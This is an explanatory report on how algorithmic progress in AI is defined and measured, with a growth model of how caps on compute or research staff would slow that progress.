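# How limits on compute and research staff would affect the pace of algorithmic progress in AI

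## What algorithmic progress is and what produces it

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better training methods, model designs and data. Together with growth in computing hardware and in spending on it, algorithmic progress accounts for much of the rapid improvement in AI systems. The research that produces it requires people, computers for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. If one of these became scarce, progress would presumably slow, but economists and AI researchers still disagree about how much.

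### Training compute and capability

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, called the loss. Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, T is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active for any one token, so the formula gives roughly 10^25 FLOP.

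More training compute buys a bigger model, more text, or both. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and others had fitted to training runs in 2022. With the constants renamed, it reads:

loss = c + a / N^p + b / D^q

Here c is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Raising N and D shrinks these two terms, but each further reduction takes a larger increase than the last, so people in the field usually think in multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts.

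A lower loss is not itself a capability, but test scores do rise with training compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examined scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above 10^24 operations of training compute, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase.

### Reaching the same capability with less

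On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, the models that one training recipe can produce form a rising line. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes a better recipe as one that moves this line to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute.

Suppose an innovation cuts the training compute needed to reach some level of capability from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^25. Its *compute-equivalent gain* is 3, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit without the innovation. *Algorithmic efficiency*, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed capability, so A has tripled. *Effective compute* is A multiplied by the training compute used, T. If A was 1 before the innovation, a new run that uses 10^25 operations has an effective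 compute of 3 × 10^25.

The developer can use the saving to reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. A factor of 3 is a little under half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so on Denain's slope a developer who kept T at 10^25 would gain about 6 points on GPQA Diamond. Gains from separate innovations multiply if the innovations do not overlap, so gains of 3 and 2 combine to give 6. Two innovations that fix the same problem will yield less than the product of their separate gains.

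Ho and colleagues report that Hernandez and Brown re-ran published image classifiers in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44.

Epoch AI points out in its essay that the word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading here, because much of the gain may come from data: filtering out bad text, choosing a better mixture, or having one model write training material for another. The largest reductions in training compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, though that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation by itself also does not produce a model better than the best one already trained, so it helps developers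 who are behind more than those in the lead.

This definition covers only training, so it excludes even large reductions in the compute needed to run a finished model. For example, with a million tokens of text in context, DeepSeek's largest V4 model needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The picture of a line sliding sideways also assumes that an innovation helps small and large training runs equally. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that many measured gains may come more from ever larger runs than from many new ideas.

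### From a proposal to a frontier model

Research has three main inputs. Research staff (L) think of ideas, write code and interpret results. Experiment compute (E) is the compute used for trial runs, as distinct from the final run of a released model. AI research labour is the work of AI systems that write code and launch and analyse experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines all three into a single quantity, research effort (R), and models the rate at which A improves as depending on it.

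The history of an optimizer called Muon helps show where each input is used. An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. The standard optimizer for large models was AdamW. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule that evens out each update so that a model does not learn only along a few dominant directions. They compared it with AdamW and two other optimizers on a model of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and reported over 30 per cent more learning per training example for under 3 per cent more running time. Up to this point the main input was human thought, and the experiments were small.

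For anyone training a model hundreds of times larger, that result justified only further testing. Staff at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tested Muon and found that its advantage shrank in bigger runs. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's parameters and layer outputs kept growing until they strained the number format used in training. The team fixed this with weight decay, an existing technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. To test the fix, they trained a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens with each of AdamW, plain Muon and Muon plus weight decay. Plain Muon learned faster than Muon plus weight decay at first, but the version with weight decay ended up ahead of both alternatives.

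Muon's second fault was that the size of its updates depended on the shape of each block of parameters, so some parts of a model learned too slowly while others became unstable. To choose a correction, the team needed only further runs of 800-million-parameter models, which it judged after just 4 billion tokens.

The team then measured the gain by training models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They first searched for the best settings for AdamW, the older method, to make the comparison fair. Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.9. The two fitted curves are not quite parallel (loss falls with compute to the power 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW), so this figure applies to the range tested and might change well outside it.

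A larger trial then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with about 16 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are used for each token. Partway through training, at 1.2 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues compared it with a matching model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored higher on a programming test (37.2 against 29.3) but slightly lower on a test of mixed reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3). Staff also had to write new software to spread the work over many chips, because Muon needs a whole block of updates at once, while AdamW can process the block piece by piece. By 2026 DeepSeek was using Muon to train V4.

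The table shows how the runs grew in scale. The last column applies the 6 × N × D rule, where N counts only the active parameters if a model uses just some of its parameters.

| Purpose of the run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot: test of weight decay | 0.8 billion | 100 billion | 5 × 10^20 |
| Moonshot: largest run used to measure the gain | 1.5 billion | 39 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
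| Moonshot: full Moonlight run | 2.2 billion active | 5.7 trillion | 8 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek: final run of V4-Pro | 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 10^25 |

The compute in every row above the last helped to establish whether the idea worked, although Moonshot also released Moonlight as a model. The last row is training compute for a frontier-scale product. Each run that exposed a fault used about a twenty-thousandth of the compute of DeepSeek's final run. Developers' total experiment compute also includes tests of ideas that, unlike Muon, fail. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." DeepSeek had this problem with hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information between a model's layers. Training often became unstable when the company stacked many such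 layers, and it adopted the idea only in a modified form that stops signals from growing as they pass through.

The published account of Muon barely mentions research work done by AI, but a similar project now would involve it. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its researchers use the model to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results, the same tasks that occupied Moonshot's staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of new code as of May 2026, and that people still choose most of the problems and directions.

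AI labour saves human time, but it runs on chips. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for AI coding work rose 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If this spending keeps growing, AI labour and experiments will compete for the same hardware, and a shortage of chips will reduce both.

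### Growth rates and halving times

Authors express the pace of progress in three ways, and it is easy to slip when moving between them. The yearly factor, F, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency multiplies in a year. The logarithmic growth rate, g, is the natural logarithm of that factor. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half:

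g = ln F

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / g = 8.32 / g

| Yearly factor | Logarithmic rate | Halving time | Fall in compute needed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 20.5 months | 33% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 12 months | 50% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 67% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 90% |

The same formulas convert a total change over several years into a yearly rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55. Dividing by seven years gives 0.94 a year, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 2.5 and a halving time of almost nine months.

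Logarithmic rates are useful because adding them is equivalent to multiplying growth factors. If training compute grows fourfold a year (a rate of 1.39) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (1.10), effective compute grows at 2.49, or twelvefold. Ho and colleagues separate improvements in the use of parameters from improvements in the use of data, and add the inverses of the two halving times to get the inverse of the halving time for compute. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

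Halving the pace of progress means halving the logarithm of the yearly factor. Half of 1.10 is 0.55, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.73 and a halving time of 15 months. Halving the factor of 3 itself would give 1.5, which overstates the slowdown.

### Slower growth, a halt and a cut

A limit on a research input can slow its growth, stop its growth, or reduce the amount available, and estimates for one of these cases do not carry over to the others. If a developer's experiment compute triples every year, after two years it has nine times its starting amount. If growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, it has 2.25 times the starting amount. If growth stops, it still has the starting amount, and if it loses half of its chips and cannot replace them, it has half.

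Even the halted developer keeps making progress, because its staff can run as many experiments in the second year as in the first, and new findings add to the old ones. But it loses the growth in effort that might have offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A cut also takes away experiments that the developer was already able to run, though it may be temporary. If the developer loses half its compute once and then resumes tripling every year, its experiment compute stays about 7.6 months behind the old path.

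Compute and research staff could each grow more slowly, stop growing or shrink. Anthropic names chip production and the expansion of power grids as factors that could slow AI development, and also considers a sudden loss of compute or electricity. The first two would most likely slow the growth of compute, while a sudden loss would reduce the amount available. A strict compute cap, meaning a legal or agreed limit on the operations or hardware that a developer may use, could stop growth. For staff, the equivalents are slower recruitment, a hiring freeze and layoffs.

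Forecasts of how much capability a given stock of chips will yield, and when, depend on algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Scott Alexander, whose criticism Epoch AI cites, thinks this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms and data would improve.

Compute has also become a less reliable basis for policy. When lawmakers drafted the European Union's AI Act, pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text, took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and the amount used was a reasonable guide to the model's capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) describes how distillation, synthetic data and later training for reasoning have since weakened that link. Algorithmic progress also makes a fixed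 threshold less effective over time. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer limited to 10^25 operations per training run could after two years match the capability that once required 9 × 10^25. A limit on chips, unlike a cap on single runs, would also restrict the experiments that raise efficiency. How long it would hold capability down depends on how much those experiments matter.

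## How the pace of algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from models' release dates, scores and estimated training compute. They usually estimate how much of the improvement in scores the extra compute alone would have produced, and credit the remainder to algorithms and data. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore changes the remainder too. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by added labour and capital.

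Hernandez and Brown mostly avoided this problem in their 2020 study of image classifiers, which found the 44-fold fall since AlexNet, because they could retrain the published systems cheaply and compare them on one agreed test. Dario Amodei, whose team at OpenAI produced the study and who now runs Anthropic, later put the rate at about 1.68-fold a year, a halving time of 16 months. Frontier language models are far too expensive to retrain, so researchers have mostly turned to statistical analysis of existing models.

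### Adding a time trend to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 language models that someone had tested on one of three standard collections of text. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had everything the calculation needs: the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss on the test text. They took the scaling law from the previous section and assumed that every parameter and every token becomes more useful at a steady rate:

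loss = c + a / (N × e^(ut))^p + b / (D × e^(vt))^q

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and u and v are the yearly logarithmic rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is g = u + v.

Each rate is calculated by dividing one estimate from the fit by another. If D stays the same, the logarithm of the last term falls by q × v each year. The fit estimates this yearly fall, and it estimates q from the differences between models with more and less data. Dividing the yearly fall by q gives v.

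Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91 per cent of the variation in loss among those models. It implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved roughly every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

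This estimate is still the usual historical baseline. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data leaves the central estimate at about 3 but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, still gives 2 to 6, which is close to the original interval.

The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate better data from better use of data, and that researchers may have adopted testing methods over the years that give their models better scores. Versions of the formula in which p and q change over time fitted almost as well as the chosen one. If those versions are right, the gain depends on the size of the training run, so no single yearly rate describes it.

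A more damaging objection is that the formula assumes all developers have the same algorithms in any given year, so that a university in 2025 would be as efficient as Anthropic. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing, in small tests, how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, improvements that came partly from the methods are attributed to the data, so the fit overestimates q and underestimates the rate of progress. If developers with better methods instead decide that a modest dataset is enough, the errors are reversed.

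Whitfill has some evidence that Ho and colleagues may overestimate progress. They divide by q, which their fit puts at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. Their estimate could therefore be too high by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole logarithmic rate, a yearly factor of 3 would become 1.13, and the compute needed would take more than five years to halve.

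Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and the two values of q could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes but simulated losses, in which data efficiency grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year. When better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), the fitted rate was 0.165. With a correlation of −0.5, it was 0.93. These results depend on how widely the simulated developers differ, so they are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

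A rate as low as 1.13-fold a year is hard to reconcile with what individual models can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. One pair of models on one test is weak evidence, and the newer model may have trained on data that resembles the test, but five years at 1.13-fold would give less than a doubling.

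### Lines through the most efficient models

In a simpler method, the researcher picks a level of capability and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of algorithmic progress. This method doesn't need a formula for how loss depends on parameters and data.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for models that all score about 50 on some test:

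| Release date | Training compute (operations) | Lowest so far? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10^25 | Yes |
| July 2024 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| October 2024 | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| January 2025 | 10^24 | Yes |
| July 2025 | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |

The fit excludes the October model because the July 2024 model had already scored 50 with less compute. For the other four models, the base-10 logarithms of compute are 25, 24.6, 24 and 23.6, at half-year intervals. The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.96 a year, and 10^0.96 is 9.1. So the compute needed for a score of 50 falls by a factor of about nine each year, which means it halves in just under four months.

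Now suppose the developer of the first model had poor methods and compensated with more compute, using 4 × 10^25 operations. The later models are the same as before, but the line now falls by 1.32 a year, so this one change more than doubles the estimated yearly factor, to 21-fold.

Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, he estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell. The average rate, weighted by his own judgement of how much each level should count, was about 60-fold a year, which means the compute needed halved every two months. The median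 rate was 16-fold a year, or a halving about every three months. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The median is probably the better of the two summaries, since one of Scher's capability levels gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Very short gaps between models can produce even more extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. That figure mostly reflects differences between two companies' methods in the same summer.

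Scher calls his result catch-up progress, meaning how quickly a developer can match a capability that already exists. This is easier than reaching a new capability, because the follower knows that the target is attainable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress is the right measure for predicting when a dangerous capability will become cheap to reproduce, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leading developers' own methods improve.

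### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks, which makes a long trend hard to follow on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using 1,324 scores. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty H and a slope s:

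score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − H)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare even two models with no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, with zero set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

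To separate algorithms from compute, the researchers assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln T + b

The slope k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. k was estimated from groups of models that share a recipe but differ in size: three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average was 0.168. Subtracting k × ln T from the capability of each frontier model gives b, which rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly improvement has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

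This estimate is based on twelve models from one company, and it changes a great deal with k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better recipes must account for more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to exclude it. Their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

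They also estimated the rate of progress in other ways. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 0.22 and progress of only 2.7-fold a year, but this k is probably too high, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives 20-fold a year, but the two effects are hard to separate because compute rose over time. Fitting lines through the most efficient models, as in Scher's method, gives rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

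### Controlled experiments

In an ablation experiment, a researcher trains a model with and without an innovation, keeping everything else the same. Doing this at several sizes produces two curves of loss against compute, and the horizontal distance between them is the compute-equivalent gain. Moonshot's comparison of Muon with AdamW worked this way. To measure progress over a decade, the researcher has to rebuild old designs and add the later innovations to them.

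Whitfill recommends experiments because the researcher decides which model gets which algorithm, so a developer's choices cannot distort the result. Experiments also show which innovations produced the gain, which the statistical methods cannot do.

Its main drawback is that it takes a lot of compute, which limits the size of the runs. The runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most about 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the number in DeepSeek's final V4 run, and a gain measured at that size may not hold for larger models. The total also leaves out any improvement the researcher did not test. A study of model designs, for example, will miss most of the gains from better data and post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

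### Current estimates

Anson Ho, who co-authored both the 2024 study and the benchmark scale, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He is persuaded that progress is fast because several approaches, with different faults, all give rates of several-fold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because the approaches share much of their data and some of their faults.

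Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks two changes were very important: the transformer design and a corrected balance between model size and data. He guesses that everything else in the core learning method has added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. That figure excludes better data.

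Byrnes also doubts Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year, because it may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but connecting them is so difficult that the share of capacity it uses falls from 60 per cent to 40. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. Recording this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also counting all the new chips as growth in compute, would count the same improvement twice.

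Byrnes's own check shows how much the measured pace depends on the unit. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a small open-source program, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this splits roughly into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year.

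Newer publications have not settled the matter. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on AI governance, gives a range of 3 to 60, but takes it from the 2024 study, Scher's analysis and Ho's review. Later entries in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, cover topics such as the use of AI in coding and the difficulty of dividing research among many AI systems, but do not appear to include a new overall rate.

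*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the most recent pooled estimate, a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. Half the weight goes to an estimate of how fast the compute needed to *run* a model of fixed ability has fallen (1.17). The other half is split equally among three training estimates, which come from the 2024 language-model study (0.99), a similar study of image classifiers (0.92), and the ablation experiments, counting only the gains that do not depend on the size of the run (0.09). Without the ablation figure, and with its weight shared between the other two training estimates, the pooled rate would be 1.06, or 2.9-fold.

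| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (updated) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (Scher's forecast) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on a joint scale | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Pool, half of it the compute to run models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

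The drop from Ho's estimate of 10 in February to Tadepalli's 2.5 in October does not show a slowdown, because Tadepalli mostly pools older studies and gives the most weight to a different quantity. For training, the evidence supports an estimate not much more precise than "several-fold a year".

### What the estimates include by accident

Beren Millidge argues that much of the measured progress comes from data, and Ho's review for Epoch AI finds the argument largely convincing. Developers now tailor much of their training text to the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend heavily on it. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, has had revenue of over $1 billion. But Ho notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. Anyone who assumes that all the measured progress came from experiments on algorithms will misjudge how a chip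 shortage would affect it.

Distillation causes a different problem because the teacher's compute is not counted. In the invented example above, the last model might have reached a score of 50 with 4 × 10^23 operations only because it learned from a model trained with 10^25. Distilled models are difficult to remove from the data because companies often do not disclose which models are distilled. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put the known distilled models back into their data, their estimate fell only from 6 to about 5, so the effect seems small, at least with their method.

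Post-training can make an estimate too low or too high. The 2024 study leaves out the benefits of post-training, which can be large. According to figures collected in Ho's review, the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a 10-fold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Studies that use recent benchmark scores capture such benefits but often leave out the compute used to achieve them, because few developers publish it. If a company uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training and reports only the pre-training, its methods will look twice as efficient as they are.

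Developers can also train models for the tests themselves. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results the big developers publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, compared with frontier growth of 0.55 units a year, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but models may still have improved more on tests of every kind than at ordinary work.

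### Detecting a slowdown

A constant error does little harm when measuring changes in the pace of progress. If an estimate of the logarithmic rate is always twice the true rate, it will still fall by half when the true rate does. Errors that change when compute or staff become scarce are more worrying.

The worst of these errors is probably a wrong value for k, the effect of compute. Suppose the true k is 0.22 but researchers use 0.168 (both values appear in Ho, Denain and colleagues' work). If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, the researchers will credit some of the benefit of compute to algorithms and report 6.5-fold algorithmic progress a year. If training compute then stops growing while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the reported figure will drop to 4.2-fold, a fall of 23 per cent in the logarithmic rate. If the researchers' k were too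 high instead, the same method would hide part of a real slowdown. Innovations that help large training runs more than small ones would also distort the measurement, because their benefit stops growing when the runs do.

Undisclosed compute is nearly as serious a problem, because a limit gives developers a reason to shift compute to uses it does not cover. If a cap applied only to pre-training, they could spend more on post-training or on generating synthetic data. Estimates based on pre-training compute would then show algorithms improving faster just as the cap began to constrain developers. A limit could also change the bias that Whitfill describes. If it forced all the leading developers to train with the same amount of compute, better methods would no longer be associated with larger training runs, and estimates from before and after the limit would not be comparable.

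Catch-up rates are likely to be late in reflecting a change in the pace of algorithmic progress. In the invented example, every model after the first matches a capability that already existed in January 2024. If the leaders had stopped improving that month, the followers could still have produced the same line by copying what the leaders knew. Catch-up would also slow if leading companies stopped others from training on their outputs, even if research went on as before. Training for tests matters less here, unless developers start doing much more of it.

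Even without these biases, a slowdown would have to be large or long to stand out. Halving the pace from Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year gives 3.2-fold, which is well inside his interval for the present rate. Comparing one method's results over time is more promising. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho, Denain and colleagues could detect a doubling in the growth of capabilities within two or three months. But when they simulated no change, they still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. On real data, they found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This growth comes from compute and algorithms together, so working out the share due to algorithms again requires a value for k.

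## How progress depends on research effort

A slowdown could take years to show up in measurements of progress, so forecasts of a limit's effects depend on a model of how research effort turns into better algorithms. Nearly all published estimates use an equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), which is about whole economies. The equation assumes that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries did not fit many economists' models at the time, in which doubling the number of researchers permanently raised an economy's growth rate. The number of researchers in those countries had risen for decades, but their growth rates had not.

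### The growth equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

g_A = m × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g_A is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, R is research effort, and m is a constant that depends only on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. Doubling R immediately doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. A value below 1 represents the parallelisation penalty, which arises because two teams working at the same time may find the same improvement, and the second discovery adds nothing.

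The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Suppose a team's work raises efficiency by 10 per cent in a month. Once efficiency has doubled, the same effort will raise it by 5 per cent a month if β is 1, by about 7 per cent if β is 0.5, and still by 10 per cent if β is zero.

To see how the pace changes over time, take logarithms of both sides:

ln g_A = ln m + λ ln R − β ln A

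Over time, ln R rises at the rate g_R and ln A at the rate g_A, so:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

This is the adjustment rule. Growing effort pushes the pace of progress up by λ g_R, and the rising difficulty of ideas pulls it down by β g_A. If progress is very fast, difficulty rises faster than effort can offset, and the pace falls. If progress is slow, the pace rises. It settles where the two terms are equal:

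g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

Economists call this state a balanced growth path. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1 and research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency will eventually triple every year too. The long-run pace depends on how fast effort grows, not on its amount.

The amount of research effort still matters greatly over any period a policymaker is likely to care about. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) estimates that more than 80 per cent of growth in US income per person since 1950 came from changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research. In the paper's model, such changes do not affect growth in the very long run.

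### Working through the limits

Suppose that A and R have both tripled every year for some time. Their logarithmic growth rates are both 1.10 per year, so the return to research is 1. We cannot tell from this history whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5, because either pair gives the same steady growth. The difference matters only when the growth rate of effort changes, because β determines how quickly the pace of progress adjusts.

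The table gives the pace at several moments as a yearly factor, and the level of A after five years if A starts at 1. In the last row for each pair, the developer loses half its research effort on the first day, then resumes tripling it every year from the lower level.

| λ and β | Research effort | Pace at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | A after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
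| Either pair | Keeps tripling | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 243 |
| Both 1 | Growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 19 |
| Both 1 | Growth stops | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Both 1 | Halved, then triples yearly | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 122 |
| Both 0.5 | Growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Both 0.5 | Growth stops | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 14 |
| Both 0.5 | Halved, then triples yearly | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 128 |

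When the growth of effort slows to 1.5-fold a year, progress ends up at 1.5-fold a year as well, but it takes a while to get there. Jones derives a formula for the time the growth rate needs to move half way from its old value g_0 to its new long-run value g\*:

half-life = ln(1 + g\*/g_0) / (β g\*)

In the example, the half-life of the transition is about nine months if β is 1 and nineteen months if β is 0.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the long-run formula and ignores the transition, on the grounds that its half-life is only months while compute grows so fast. That is reasonable if β is near 1. If β were as low as 0.2, the value Jones reports for computer chips, the half-life in the example would be almost four years, and forecasts from the long-run formula would put the slowdown much too early.

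If effort stops growing, the term λ g_R disappears from the adjustment rule. What remains implies that 1/g_A rises by β every year, so:

g_A(t) = g_0 / (1 + β g_0 t)

With a β of 1, the logarithmic rate falls from 1.10 to 0.52 after one year and 0.34 after two, which are yearly factors of about 1.7 and 1.4. Each year's research still adds 1.1 to A, raising it from 1 to 2.1, then 3.2, then 4.3, but that increase is a shrinking percentage of A. Tadepalli relies on this property to argue that a fixed population of automated researchers cannot generate exponential growth.

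In the first months of a halt, progress would continue at close to its normal pace. With a β of 1, the pace after one month would still be 2.7-fold a year, and after three months 2.4-fold. Fast progress in the first quarter therefore wouldn't show that a hiring freeze or a limit on chips had failed.

A cut in research effort slows progress most on the first day. If λ is 1, losing half of R halves the logarithmic rate, and the pace drops from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year. The pace then recovers, because effort is again tripling every year while ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than before. If effort instead stopped growing, progress would take about eleven months to slow to 1.7-fold a year.

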